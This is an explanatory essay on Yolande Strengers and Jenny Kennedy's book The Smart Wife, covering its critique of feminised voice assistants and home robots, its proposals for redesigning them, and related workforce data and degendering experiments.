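# The Smart Wife: Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy's proposals for a feminist reboot of smart home devices

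## The book's diagnosis and its case for reform

In *The Smart Wife* (2020), the Australian researchers Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy argue that many of the devices people now bring into their homes imitate an old-fashioned idea of the housewife, and that their makers should redesign them. The devices include voice assistants (software such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa that answers spoken requests aloud), robot vacuum cleaners, companion robots and sex robots. The first seven chapters are mostly diagnosis. The eighth and last, "The Smart Wife Reboot", presents the proposals as a nine-step "manifesta", a feminised spelling of "manifesto".

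Strengers and Kennedy both study how people live with technology at home. When Digital Trends interviewed them about the new book for *It's time to give Siri, Alexa, and other smart home devices a feminist reboot*, Strengers was an associate professor of human-centred computing at Monash University and Kennedy was a postdoctoral research fellow at RMIT University, both in Melbourne. Strengers is now a professor at Monash, where she works across digital sociology, human-computer interaction and human geography, and leads a project on "cute" home robots that runs until 2029. Kennedy is now an associate professor in media and communication at RMIT. According to ADM+S, a research centre where she is an investigator, she now concentrates on digital inclusion, meaning access to technology for groups such as low-income families, rural women and remote Indigenous communities.

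Strengers told Monash Lens, in *Help or hindrance*, that the "smart wife" caught her interest while she was studying the environmental impact and usefulness of networked devices. In her review for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, Linda Paxling lists the book's evidence: interviews, observation and home tours in Australian households, interviews with people in the Australian smart home industry, and an analysis of promotional videos and of press and trade articles from several countries. Methods like these can show how owners talk about a device and how companies sell it, but they can't measure whether owning one changes how anyone treats women, which the last step of the argument depends on.

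### What counts as a smart wife

Strengers and Kennedy use "smart wife" to mean any digital, connected or robotic device that does work traditionally expected of a wife. This work, which they call wifework, consists of housekeeping, homemaking, caring, emotional support and sex. A device qualifies by the work it does, so a silent robot vacuum is a smart wife, and so is Siri when it reminds someone to pick up the dry cleaning. Most smart wives are also feminised, meaning they have a feminine name, voice, manner, body or role, whether or not the maker calls them female.

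Four of the chapters are named after machines. Rosie is the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, and many owners name their robot vacuums after her. Pepper is a Japanese humanoid robot of ambiguous gender. Sofya Porfirieva's Russian review of the book, *Она* ("Her", 2021), retells that chapter's account of a CNN interview with Pepper, which the presenter, Samuel Burke, treated as a first date. Burke asked whether Pepper was a boy or a girl. The robot answered that it was only a robot, but Burke kept using feminine pronouns. When the machine broke down mid-conversation and an identical one replaced it, he joked that this was the good thing about dating robots. Strengers and Kennedy interpret the joke as a nostalgic wish for a replaceable woman.

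Alexa held 60 percent of the US market for voice-enabled speakers in 2019, against 24 percent for Google Home, according to Kennedy and Strengers in *Voice assistants*, an extract from the Alexa chapter. Harmony, a sex robot from the US company RealDoll, has 18 personality traits that buyers can adjust, including jealous, shy and insecure, and its software stores the owner's favourite food. In *Male-Order Brides*, an excerpt adapted for *Slate*, Strengers and Kennedy (2020) also describe the Japanese assistant Azuma Hikari, an anime hologram in a glass tube about 30 centimetres high. Its creators call it a "bride character". It greets its "master" at the door, sends him messages during the day asking him to come home early, and switches off the lights when he leaves.

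Putting a vacuum cleaner and a sex robot in one category may seem a stretch. Strengers defends the grouping, at least for the talking devices, by saying that sex robots and voice assistants share servile personalities and quite similar voice software. The vacuum cleaner belongs there only because of the work it does, and the arguments about voice and personality apply to it weakly.

Strengers and Kennedy argue that demand for all these machines comes from a "wife drought". *Choose Your Own Smart Wife*, a workshop exercise that reprints the opening of the book's last chapter, attributes the drought to rising divorce rates, more women in paid work, continuing stigma against men who stay home with children, and a lack of support for the unpaid work that women used to do. Women still do around 75 percent of that work worldwide, according to a passage from the book quoted by the historian of technology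 Rachel Maines. The drought is therefore a shortage of people willing to do the work unpaid. A society could respond by paying for care, or men could do more of it. Technology companies offer a machine instead, and some governments like the idea. Strengers and Kennedy cite the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who sees a push in Japan to use care robots to free women's time for having children.

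### From the makers' choice to the feedback on women

The argument starts with the commercial problem of persuading people to let a company's microphone into their kitchens. Strengers told Monash Lens that firms chose feminised personas because most people find a woman's voice comforting, and because inventors wanted a compliant, non-threatening character. *Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy on the Smart Wife*, a summary of their talk by the University of Toronto's Institute for Gender and the Economy, calls the feminisation a deliberate strategy to make the public comfortable with devices that are arriving fast. Strengers and Kennedy also draw on the human-computer interaction researchers Clifford Nass and Corina Yen, who found that an interactive system's success depends partly on whether people like it.

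There are two claims about motive here, and they need different evidence. A company could learn from any customer survey that buyers like the voice, and could act on it without holding any view of women at all. That designers wanted compliance in particular is a claim about intent, and much harder to document. (The argument mostly survives without it, since what comes next concerns the character of the persona, whatever the reason someone chose it.)

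That character, Strengers and Kennedy say, is the white, middle-class American housewife of the 1950s, who is pleasant, helpful and always available. "It's not so much that she's a wife, necessarily, that's the problem," Strengers told Digital Trends; she objects to the type of wife and the type of woman. Scale makes the problem worse. Siri appeared in 2011 and reached nearly 150 million iPhones in its first year, so within little more than a year, one company's idea of an agreeable young woman had set expectations around the world. The 1950s housewife is the main model but not the only one. Paxling notes that in China, India, Japan and South Korea the typical persona is younger, more timid and more sexualised.

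Strengers and Kennedy draw on a well-known finding that humans readily attribute feelings and character to computers. The standard example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to turn a user's statements into a therapist's questions. He was dismayed at how quickly his colleagues confided in it. When the machine has a woman's voice, people attribute a stereotyped character to it. Drivers prefer a female voice in a navigation system but then distrust its directions. US fighter pilots nicknamed a cockpit warning voice "Bitchin' Betty" because it grew louder and sterner when they ignored it.

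Strengers saw something similar in her own fieldwork. When she interviewed people at home, the assistant sometimes answered her question or interrupted the conversation, and the owners apologised that it was glitchy or not as clever as they had hoped. They blamed the female persona, if only in jest, rather than the company that built it. This habit gives chapter six its title, "Bitches with Glitches".

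This is decent evidence that people hear a malfunction as a feminine failing, but weaker evidence for the next claim in *Male-Order Brides*, that people's treatment of such devices carries over into how they treat other people, "and women in particular". Kennedy was more modest when she spoke to Digital Trends. She worries that abuse of a feminised object can "help normalize" abuse, and says critics of sex robots are not necessarily predicting that an owner will go out and do the same to women. Normalisation through a culture is slower than imitation by an individual, and harder to test. Maines considers the worry about people who swear at their machines purely conjectural.

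The devices' effect on housework gets less attention than the shouting, though Strengers and Kennedy have more evidence for it. They argue that when a gadget does a job silently, it makes the job seem "mundane, easy, and valueless", and devalues the people who did it before. In practice, someone has to clear the floor before the robot vacuum starts and rescue it when it gets stuck. Someone also has to choose the devices, connect them to the wi-fi and fix them when they lose their connection. Researchers call this digital housekeeping, and in the households Strengers and Kennedy studied, mostly men did it, often almost as a hobby. Kennedy points out that a partner who is untangling the robot vacuum isn't folding the laundry, which may then fall to the other person. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made a similar point about earlier appliances, which promised to save labour but created "more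 work for mother". Strengers fears that smart devices could halt the progress some societies have made towards sharing the work at home.

In *Smart wife in crisis*, an essay from the first months of the pandemic, Strengers also argued that a friendly feminine manner draws attention away from what the company behind it wants, namely sales and household data. She saw another reason for distrust in assistants' responses to sexually abusive comments, which had been indifferent and sometimes encouraging.

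### The UNESCO report and the "blush" reply

That last complaint already had a famous example. In May 2019, more than a year before the book, UNESCO published *I'd blush if I could* (West, Kraut and Ei Chew, 2019), a report on closing gender gaps in digital skills. The title is the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a bitch, as UNESCO's partner organisation EQUALS explains in *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019). By April 2019 Apple had replaced it with a flatter one, "I don't know how to respond to that", but EQUALS held that the assistant's submissiveness in the face of abuse had not changed since 2011.

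Apple made this edit before UNESCO published and well before Strengers and Kennedy did. Monash Lens attributes it to widespread criticism and pressure, which is plausible, but the book came too late to be part of that pressure.

West and colleagues raised several concerns about assistants that speak with a female voice by default, including that they spread gender bias and model acceptance of harassment and verbal abuse. Neowin counted five such concerns in *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices*. Porfirieva mentions another, that these assistants make women the "face" of glitches and errors. *The Smart Wife* repeats all these concerns and quotes the UNESCO report. That report was about digital skills and used voice assistants as an illustration, while Strengers and Kennedy cover the whole household, including robots, sex and who does the chores.

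### Divorce or reform

The last chapter begins by weighing the smart wife's benefits against its problems. The devices are helpful and friendly, and they can be fun for the whole household. But Kennedy and Strengers list many problems. The devices cannot consent to what people ask of them, and most cannot object to abuse. They expose people, especially women, to security and privacy risks. Nobody designs them to rigorous environmental rules, and only people with money, a home and an internet connection can have one. Kennedy and Strengers then offer two "familiar marital paths". People can divorce the smart wife, or everyone involved can change, which means overhauling the devices and the people who design, build and use them.

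Strengers and Kennedy choose the second, mainly for practical reasons. Assistants already come built into phones, televisions and speakers, so asking people to give them up is unrealistic, and it would put the burden on consumers when companies and regulators have the power to change things. They also think giving up the devices would be a real loss for some people. Porfirieva reports their point that some owners find the devices useful, treat them with respect and even feel friendship or love for them. Women also stand to gain most from care robots that help with dementia, because they live longer than men and are more likely to develop it.

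Most of this is a case against divorce, since it shows that the devices are hard to get rid of. It offers much less evidence on whether the companies that profit from the present design would agree to change it.

Porfirieva also objects to Strengers and Kennedy's description of smart wives as "women in servitude". She asks whether a device becomes a woman because its maker gave it a feminine voice and its owner is rude to it. If so, she suspects, the definition of a woman has shrunk to the experience of oppression. The phrase is partly a joke, like much of the book's language, but her objection has some force because Strengers and Kennedy want to loosen the tie between femininity and service.

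### The ecofeminist objection

Strengers and Kennedy themselves raise the most serious objection to reform. Chapter four draws on ecofeminism, which connects the exploitation of nature with the exploitation of women. Their main evidence is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler traced a single Amazon Echo, the speaker that houses Alexa, from the mining of its materials to its disposal and found toxic waste, hazardous manufacturing and insecure jobs, largely in the Global South. Strengers and Kennedy add that Alexa's soothing voice helps keep users from thinking about these harms.

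The book also criticises smart home devices for their energy use. They stay on standby around the clock and depend on distant servers, although the industry markets smart homes as a way to save electricity. Monash Lens cites estimates that data centres produced 0.3 percent of global carbon emissions in 2018, and information technology as a whole more than 2 percent. Those totals cover every kind of networked computing, so they show that the hidden emissions exist but not how much comes from smart wives. The evidence on mining and labour is more specific because Crawford and Joler followed one product.

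If the reboot succeeds in making assistants that far more people are happy to live with, companies will sell more of them, and each one needs its own minerals, factory workers and server time. Paxling similarly argues that more technology for more people doesn't fit with an ecofeminist view. In response, Strengers and Kennedy reject the idea that the smart wife is universally good, but they ask for improvements anyway because the devices will probably keep spreading. They draw on the precautionary principle (avoid actions that could cause ecological harm) and the rule that polluters pay, and they take some hope from "right to repair" laws, which aim to make devices last longer.

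Reviewing *The Smart Wife* for *Times Higher Education*, Catherine Rottenberg (2020) noted that Strengers and Kennedy set out "pragmatically" to reboot smart wives rather than call for their elimination or for the abolition of "exploitative neoliberal capitalism". She concluded that they make a good case for trying. But a better-designed assistant would not resolve the crisis of care that opens her review: costly childcare, shrinking state support for the old, and underpaid women, often migrants, who fill the gap.

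### The manifesta in outline

Strengers told Digital Trends that the nine steps were not an "easy-fix, one-size-fits-all solution". Reviewers, and the authors in interviews and talks, have singled out the following demands, some of which may belong to the same step:

- Queer the smart wife, that is, design devices that depart from conventional gender roles in varied ways.
- Change who gets to code, which Kennedy calls one of the main steps.
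- Bring more women into the technology industry.
- Give people from the social sciences and humanities a part in design alongside the engineers.
- Rethink what counts as feminine and masculine, and raise the value that society puts on femininity.
- Build in affirmative consent, the standard by which agreement must be active and open to withdrawal.
- Write clear ethical guidelines for how companies design and develop the devices and how the devices interact with the world.

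## Changing who designs and imagines the devices

Kennedy sums up one of the manifesta's main demands as "who gets to code". She and Strengers want more women at every level of technical work, and anthropologists, sociologists and writers on design teams. They also want film-makers to invent new kinds of household helper, because roboticists keep borrowing the old ones.

Kennedy told Digital Trends that more women in the industry would change the perspectives people bring to the early design phases and how they picture the "imagined future user". A team has to guess who will use a product long before anyone uses it, and designers with only their own lives to go on will tend to picture someone like themselves. Paxling points out that it is odd for companies that build machines for housework to have neglected women as a source of ideas, since women do most of the housework.

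Kennedy also cares about when the new people arrive. Speaking to DW for *Do Siri and Alexa need a feminist reboot?* (2020), she objected to companies that build a product first and then have a gender and diversity team "do a usability patch up on it". By the time a prototype exists, its designers have settled what it is for, whom it serves and what manner it has. A reviewer who turns up then can reword a bad reply, but can't easily reopen the question of why the assistant behaves like a maid. (Apple's rewrite of Siri's "blush" reply was a fix of about this size.)

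A few junior hires would not be enough either. DW's interviewer mentioned that the European Space Agency had one woman in its top 11 management posts, and asked whether that was necessarily a problem. Kennedy thought it was, and also criticized everything that had led to only one woman being in a position to reach that level.

This argument combines two possible benefits of a more varied team. The team might build a device that works well for more people, and it might build one that is less like a 1950s housewife. It could easily do one without the other. For example, an assistant could understand every voice in the house and still respond coyly to insults.

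### The workforce since 2020

The book's workforce figures, which Monash Lens quotes, describe the industry before 2020. The nearest recent numbers come from LinkedIn, which analysed its members' job histories. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reported its findings on hiring in the United States. For Google's workforce as a whole, HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025) gives the share in the company's 2024 report. ("DEI" stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

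| People counted | Men's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US programmers, 2017 | over 75% | The book |
| Technical posts at Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and General Electric | 77–83% | The book |
| Technical posts at Amazon | just over 63% | The book |
| AI research staff at Facebook | 85% | The book |
| AI research staff at Google | 90% | The book |
| All Google staff in the US, 2024 report | about 66% | HR Brew |
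| New hires to US AI jobs, 2025 | 74% | Axios |
| New hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | 82% | Axios |

The last two rows count different things from the 85 and 90 percent above them, so the lower figures don't show progress. The book's numbers cover everyone who held a research post at two companies, while LinkedIn's cover one year's new hires into a much broader set of jobs at all sorts of employers. "Member of technical staff", a title common at AI labs for people who mix research with engineering, is probably the closest match to the book's researchers, and men still took more than four in five of those jobs.

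According to Google's own figures, women made up 29.0 percent of its US staff in 2014 and 33.8 percent in the 2024 report, though the figures do not allow the same comparison for technical posts. HR Brew notes that the overall share had barely moved since 2022. Women's share of leadership roles rose faster, from 26.7 percent in 2020 to 32.8 percent in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Across the technology sector, the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) put women's participation at nearly one-third and added that companies still struggle to keep the women they hire.

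Women are also unevenly spread across AI jobs. Axios found that data annotators, who label the examples that AI systems learn from, are split about evenly between men and women. Their median pay is $51,000, while the median listed pay for a member of technical staff is $223,000. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that women hold 13 percent of top executive AI posts at AI companies across 27 countries. Kennedy's insistence on "all levels" matters because an annotator follows someone else's instructions and has little say in what an assistant is like.

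In *Are women missing out on tech jobs?*, a *Washington Examiner* column responding to the Axios story, Bowman (2026) accepts that discrimination exists but gives more weight to education and career preferences as explanations for the gap. Women earn 21 percent of computer science degrees in the United States, and only 27 percent of young women would consider a career in technology, compared with 62 percent of young men. Women make up 26 percent of AI hires, which suggests that employers are not obviously hiring fewer women than the universities produce, though the comparison is rough because many people in AI jobs studied something else. Preferences are not fixed, however, and Bowman also reports that many young women say nobody ever mentioned a technology career to them. Whether young women prefer other careers or never hear about this one, a company can't meet the book's demand through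 its own recruiting alone.

### The retreat from diversity programmes

Some of the largest companies have stopped trying to diversify their workforces, at least formally. In February 2025 Google told employees it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for representation, as Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025) reported. Later that year Google, Microsoft and Meta confirmed that they would not publish their annual workforce data, according to Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta and Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting as DEI Pullback Widens* (2025). A year earlier, Microsoft (2024) had called its diversity report its "most global, transparent report yet", but a spokesman told HR Brew that the company had since moved on to "stories, videos, and insights". Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did publish figures in 2025.

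HR Brew connects the retreat to pressure from conservative activists and the Trump administration. As a result of the retreat, three of the five companies included in the book's 77 to 83 percent range no longer publish the data needed to tell whether anything has changed.

A public substitute may also disappear. Since 1966 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has required larger employers to report each year how many men and women they have in each of ten job categories. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, as Olson (2026) reported in *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. The proposal still needed public comment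 and final approval.

### Whether the team changes the product

Strengers and Kennedy give reasons to expect that different designers would make different devices. Two studies that are not about smart homes provide quantitative evidence on parts of this idea.

Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, used text analysis to sort US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010 by whether they dealt with women's health. All-female teams of inventors were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to produce a patent on women's health. Inventors seem to notice the problems of people like themselves, which is close to Kennedy's idea of the imagined user. But nobody assigned the inventors to teams, so women who already cared about women's health may have sought out that work. The result may also apply less to voice assistants, because inventors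 often have some choice of problem, while engineers on an established assistant mostly work on the existing product.

Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Samuel Deng and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to bias in software in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They had about 400 AI engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and reminders about bias. Most of the bias in the resulting 8.2 million predictions came from biased training data. The researchers found no evidence that women's code was less biased than men's. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups gave better results.

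That last finding supports mixed teams but weakens any simple argument about "who gets to code". It suggests that varied people catch each other's mistakes, though it gives no reason to think that a woman programming alone will write a fairer program. However, the engineers worked alone on a task somebody else had defined. Kennedy's claim is about the earlier stage, when people decide what to build and for whom. The patent study is more relevant to that stage, and its results are more encouraging.

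Together, the two studies make it plausible that more women on design teams would lead to devices that serve women's needs better. Neither study involved a persona, so they offer little support for the idea that those devices would stop sounding like housewives.

### Writers, anthropologists and sociologists

Bringing in other disciplines might do more for the persona, because it adds different skills as well as different people. Strengers told Digital Trends that she wants AI design to be collaborative, seen as "a social opportunity as much as it is a technical one", and no longer left to "those really technical minds".

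The household studies that Strengers and Kennedy carried out separately, each with other colleagues, give some idea of what a sociologist could contribute. A company that tests only whether its robot vacuum cleans the carpet would not learn that men usually set the devices up, which would be useful to know before designing the next model.

Writers have a more direct influence, since they decide what an assistant says. The favourite example is Jacqueline Feldman, a writer by background, whose banking chatbot Kai deflects sexual suggestions and questions about its gender. But this is a single case, and because Feldman is both a woman and a writer, it can't show which of those mattered, or whether her employer's willingness to listen mattered more. Skill with words is also no guarantee against stereotypes, since someone wrote Siri's reply "I'd blush if I could".

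### Rosie and the film industry

Strengers told Monash Lens that roboticists and AI programmers "quite often acknowledge" science fiction as their inspiration. The Roomba robot vacuum, for example, drew on Rosie from *The Jetsons*. Strengers suspects that Rosie is also the reason people find the real machines so disappointing.

Briefly's *The strange triumph of Rosie the Robot* quotes an interviewee who calls Rosie the "North Star" for household robots in many people's minds and describes the appeal as "a Jetsons world where you ask and receive". That description doesn't mention an apron or a feminine voice. A film could give the robot a new body and gender but still have it serve people on request, which would address only part of Strengers and Kennedy's complaint.

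Strengers told DW that their remedy is to challenge the film industry to come up with "new imaginations" of what these helpers could be, which might then inspire the people who build them. Designers' own accounts are fair evidence that old films influenced them, but there is some reason to doubt that new films would change the products. In *Gender Imaginaries in sci-fi and real-life AI*, Moratti, Hellstrand and colleagues (2026) compare the 1975 film *The Stepford Wives*, in which men replace their wives with obedient robots, with its 2004 remake and with current assistants. They argue that the "fembot", a robot in the form of a woman, has become less prominent in Hollywood because audiences had seen too much of it, but persists in technology design.

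If that's right, films have already moved some way in the direction Strengers and Kennedy want, but the products haven't followed. The lag may just be a matter of time, since a designer who is 45 today grew up on older films, or companies may be keeping the feminine persona because it sells. The evidence that Hollywood has moved is also not overwhelming. Moratti and colleagues themselves list *Her*, *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner 2049*, all from 2013 or later, as examples of robots embodied as women. Their interpretive method can show that an app resembles a film, but not that one produced the other. Maines, writing in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2023), finds the book's worries about film portrayals exaggerated.

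### Would a different team be free to choose?

Hiring different designers may not be enough if feminisation is a deliberate sales strategy, as Strengers herself describes it. She told DW that it "makes a lot of sense" commercially. An all-male team that chose a feminine voice without thinking might choose differently if women and anthropologists joined it. But if the company chose the voice because customers readily accept it in their homes, a more diverse team will face the same sales targets and may well make the same choice.

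Companies may also imagine male users for commercial reasons. Paxling notes that, according to industry sales figures, men are more likely to buy smart home products. Sex robots are a niche product that sells mainly to men, so the white, heterosexual American men who created Harmony were picturing their customers as well as, perhaps, themselves. But Paxling also reports keen interest in smart home technology among women aged 18 to 35, which gives companies a commercial reason to imagine them as users too.

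Strengers's partial answer is that "there are other ways of approaching likability". To meet sales targets, companies need a device people enjoy having around, and the agreeable housewife is only one way to design one. A team with a wider range of experience might find others that sell just as well. A varied team could plausibly make the most difference here, provided such designs exist and somebody is willing to pay to look for them.

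It also depends on who sets the targets, which is a better argument for women in senior posts than for women in coding jobs alone. But executives still answer to investors and governments. The *2024 Diversity Annual Report* (Google, 2024) described making space for diverse perspectives as "inseparable from innovation", which is close to Kennedy's own premise, but Google dropped its representation goals within a year. Strengers and Kennedy do not rely on hiring alone. In their talk for the Institute for Gender and the Economy, they also wanted pressure on the companies and on the people with the power to regulate them.

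## Giving assistants other genders and personalities

Designers who want to stop modelling assistants on the 1950s housewife could most easily give them a man's voice, or a voice that listeners can't identify as male or female. Strengers and Kennedy think neither change would be enough.

### Why a new voice is not enough

When DW asked about male and genderless voices, Kennedy answered that they don't address one of the main problems, which is the kind of work the devices do in the home and how little people have valued those who did it before. She also objected that the industry still imagines a household of "2.4 people" built around a heterosexual couple. Giving Alexa a male voice would not change any of this. Strengers told Digital Trends that the devices' "fundamental personalities" need to change too. She said the present personality is only one of many forms of femininity, and arguably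 an outdated one.

An assistant's personality comes largely from its script. The design magazine AIGA Eye on Design describes how teams of writers gave the early assistants detailed backstories, and it found the same coy, submissive manner in the scripts of Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. A male voice could deliver the same lines. An assistant's name, body and tasks also matter. Lai-Tze Fan analysed hundreds of Alexa's "skills", the functions that users call up by voice, and concluded that expectations of gendered labour are part of the code, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?* Users can now change Alexa's voice, but doing so leaves its skills unchanged.

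Kennedy's answer also counts against more ambitious redesigns. If the problem is that a machine does undervalued work, no persona will fix it. At best, a better persona removes the suggestion that the work suits a certain sort of woman.

### Q, Kai and queering

The best-known attempt at degendering, or removing gender cues, is a voice called Q. Virtue, the creative agency of the media company Vice, launched it in 2019 with Copenhagen Pride. The sound designer Nis Nørgaard worked from recordings of people across the gender spectrum and settled on a pitch between 145 and 175 hertz. Listeners usually hear a voice above that range as female and one below it as male. Virtue asked people to rate the gender of different versions on a five-point scale, and adjusted the voice until 50 percent couldn't decide, 26 percent heard a man and 24 percent heard a woman.

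Half the listeners still heard a gender in Q's voice. The split is even across a group, but an individual owner may hear a man, or a woman, every day. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, cite research in which people assigned binary genders to ambiguous voices. They call a genderless voice "redundant" if the rest of the design still leads people to gender the assistant. Q is only a voice, with no dialogue or assigned tasks, so it leaves the rest of the design open.

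Jacqueline Feldman started from the script with her banking chatbot Kai, giving it plenty of personality but no gender. Kai communicates only in text and deflects questions about its gender with humorous reminders that it is a bot.

Strengers and Kennedy favour queering the smart wife over degendering it. In queer theory, to queer a category is to open it up beyond its usual two options. Porfirieva points out that they avoid the familiar tactic of neutralising the smart wife and ask whether a queered one could raise the status of both women and wives. A neutral device can't do much for that goal because, although it stops adding to the stereotype of the obliging woman, it doesn't offer a different picture of femininity. Egami, a device devised by students at a workshop run by the non-profit organisation The Feminist Internet, is closer to what Strengers and Kennedy want. It uses a drag queen's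 voice to help people whose self-worth has suffered on social media.

Writers differ on which genderless assistants count as queering. A 2020 paper that Strengers co-wrote includes Kai, even though it is genderless, because its quirky personality unsettles the expectation that an assistant must have a gender. Thred's *Why are all AI assistants feminised* reports that Salomé Gómez-Upegui, who recommends queering devices, gives Q as an example. It seems most useful to ask whether a design only removes gender cues or also replaces them with something unexpected. Q only removes them, while Kai does some of both.

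Suppose a teenager on the sofa hears the washing machine stop and tells the assistant to remind Mum to hang out the washing. A servile assistant might answer, "Of course! I'll let her know right away. Is there anything else I can do for you?" A neutral one would answer, "Reminder set," which removes the eagerness but still leaves the job to Mum. A queered assistant might have a deep, gruff voice and play a character who is passionate about clean linen: "Good sheets deserve better than a damp drum. You're nearest, so shall I remind you instead?" The voice doesn't fit the usual role, and the assistant questions who should do the job. Another household might choose a drag queen persona, since the aim is variety and not a new standard persona. But the teenager asked for a reminder and got an argument, which many owners would soon find tiresome.

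Porfirieva objects that the phrase "women in servitude" risks defining women by their oppression, and her objection matters more here than it does for the diagnosis. She grants that counting feminine-voiced machines as women broadens the idea of gender, which a queer theorist would probably welcome. But if servitude is what makes the device a woman, a designer who removes the servitude also removes the woman, leaving no femininity to queer. Queering makes sense only if a device can be feminine in some way unrelated to serving. Strengers's remark about the many forms of femininity suggests that she would agree, in which case the phrase works against the proposal.

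### Adhering, steering and queering

Strengers, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Adhering, Steering, and Queering*, worked out a more technical version of the idea a few months before the book appeared. Their subject was natural language generation, meaning software that composes text, and they compared three ways in which it could treat gender:

- Adhering follows the usual practice in the field and removes gendered wording, for example by changing "my wife" to "my partner".
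- Steering deliberately pushes against the norm, for example by writing about nurses as men and computer scientists as women.
- Queering plays with the categories, sometimes mischievously, so that the result fits neither stereotype.

Strengers and her colleagues tried all three approaches on invented texts. One was the headline "Men need to do more to help around the home, study finds", which treats housework as women's responsibility and men as helpers. They reject the adhering version, that everyone needs to do their bit, because it hides the finding that men do less. They consider the steering version, that men should do their equal share, the best fit. The queering version is a question about whether children should do all the housework, which they admit may distract from the issue. So on housework, the book's central subject, Strengers and her colleagues prefer steering to queering.

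Adhering works better with chatbots. In an invented example, an assistant called Samantha greets the user by saying it looks forward to having some fun with them. Simply deleting the name and that line removes both the female character and the flirtation. Steering could mean making every chatbot male by default. Abercrombie and colleagues think designers might consider this for assistants in servile roles, and mention the BBC's Beeb as one of the few examples. A male default would at least break the link between women and service, though it wouldn't address Kennedy's point about the value of the work.

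Strengers and colleagues acknowledge that queering is experimental, and they did not test any of the texts on users. A program can produce unusual wording by choosing words more randomly, but the result may be nonsense or a new mistake about gender. There is also no agreed way to score the output. Today's language models write playful text on request, so getting unusual wording that makes sense is mostly no longer a problem, but someone still has to judge whether a joke undermines a stereotype or repeats it.

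Adhering also has technical problems. Strengers and colleagues cite a study which found that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings (the lists of numbers software uses to represent words) only hid the bias. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) draws on queer studies to argue that such methods rest on binary thinking, and that this limits how well they can work.

Kennedy and Strengers also turned the proposal into a classroom exercise, *Choose Your Own Smart Wife*. Each participant imagines being a voice-activated system for the home and writes its introduction, covering whether it has a name or a personality, what it can do and what it won't do. The participant then chooses a voice with a text-to-speech tool and adjusts its accent, tone, pitch and speed. This order makes people define the assistant's role before its sound, a step that a company skips if it merely adds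 a male voice. Afterwards, small groups discuss whether their voices carry a gender or a race. The question about race is a good one because a designer could queer an assistant's gender without noticing its accent. *Siri, Stereotypes, and the Mechanics of Sexism* (Elder 2022) describes the commercial assistants' speech patterns as stereotypically white.

### What companies have changed

In March 2021 Apple announced that future users would choose Siri's voice when they set up a device. Until then, Siri had started with a female voice in 17 of its 21 languages, including US English. Abercrombie and colleagues describe the change as following a recommendation in the 2019 UNESCO report. Apple's announcement came within months of *The Smart Wife*, but they don't mention the book as a cause. Nor is a choice between voices what the book asked for, since the personality stays the same whichever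 voice the user picks. (Thred, writing after the announcement, still lists Siri and Google Assistant as female by default, which is hard to square with it.)

Other companies changed how they label their assistants. Google labels its assistant's voices "orange" and "red", as Porfirieva notes, and advises developers not to gender the assistant. Apple tells developers not to call Siri "she". When asked about its gender in April 2021, Siri replied that it was genderless, "like cacti and certain species of fish". That year, Amazon maintained in its guidelines that Alexa had no gender identity, but called Alexa "she" in the same sentence.

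To check whether users agreed, Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts in English and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant.

| Assistant and source | "She" or "her" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Amazon reviews | 70% | 27% |
| Alexa, Google Play reviews | 77% | 20% |
| Alexa, Reddit | 75% | 20% |
| Siri, Reddit | 81% | 11% |
| Google Assistant, Google Play reviews | 37% | 55% |
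| Google Assistant, Reddit | 11% | 80% |

Google Assistant had a female default voice at the time, but users still mostly called it "it". Abercrombie and colleagues attribute this to its name, the only one of the three that isn't also a woman's name. That is encouraging for degendering, since a name is easy to change. But the three products differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't know which voice each writer used. They collected the posts in the month of Apple's announcement, so the figures can't show whether the new set-up menu made a difference.

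They also asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?" Two annotators judged 47 percent of Google Assistant's answers to be humanlike, compared with 22 percent for Alexa and 12 percent for Siri, which mostly gave stock replies. The wording of the answers showed very little sign of gender. Users gendered Google Assistant the least even though it sounded the most human, which suggests that an assistant can have a lively personality without seeming gendered, a possibility Kai also depends on.

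Newer products often let users choose the persona. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, list ChatGPT's style presets, the character definitions on Character.AI and the backstories that users write for companions on Kindroid. In principle, these features allow the variety that queering is meant to bring, and a user could quickly write the gruff laundry enthusiast. But most people don't write personas for their software, and those who do may well write another obliging wife. Brennan and Cheong still describe female-voiced assistants as a widespread default, and cite criticism that this builds servility into consumer technology.

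ChatGPT's voice has also caused a dispute. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, say that OpenAI apparently imitated a famous actress who had refused to license her voice. The actress, Scarlett Johansson, had voiced the assistant that a man falls in love with in the film *Her*. OpenAI denied imitating her.

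### Experiments on voice and manner

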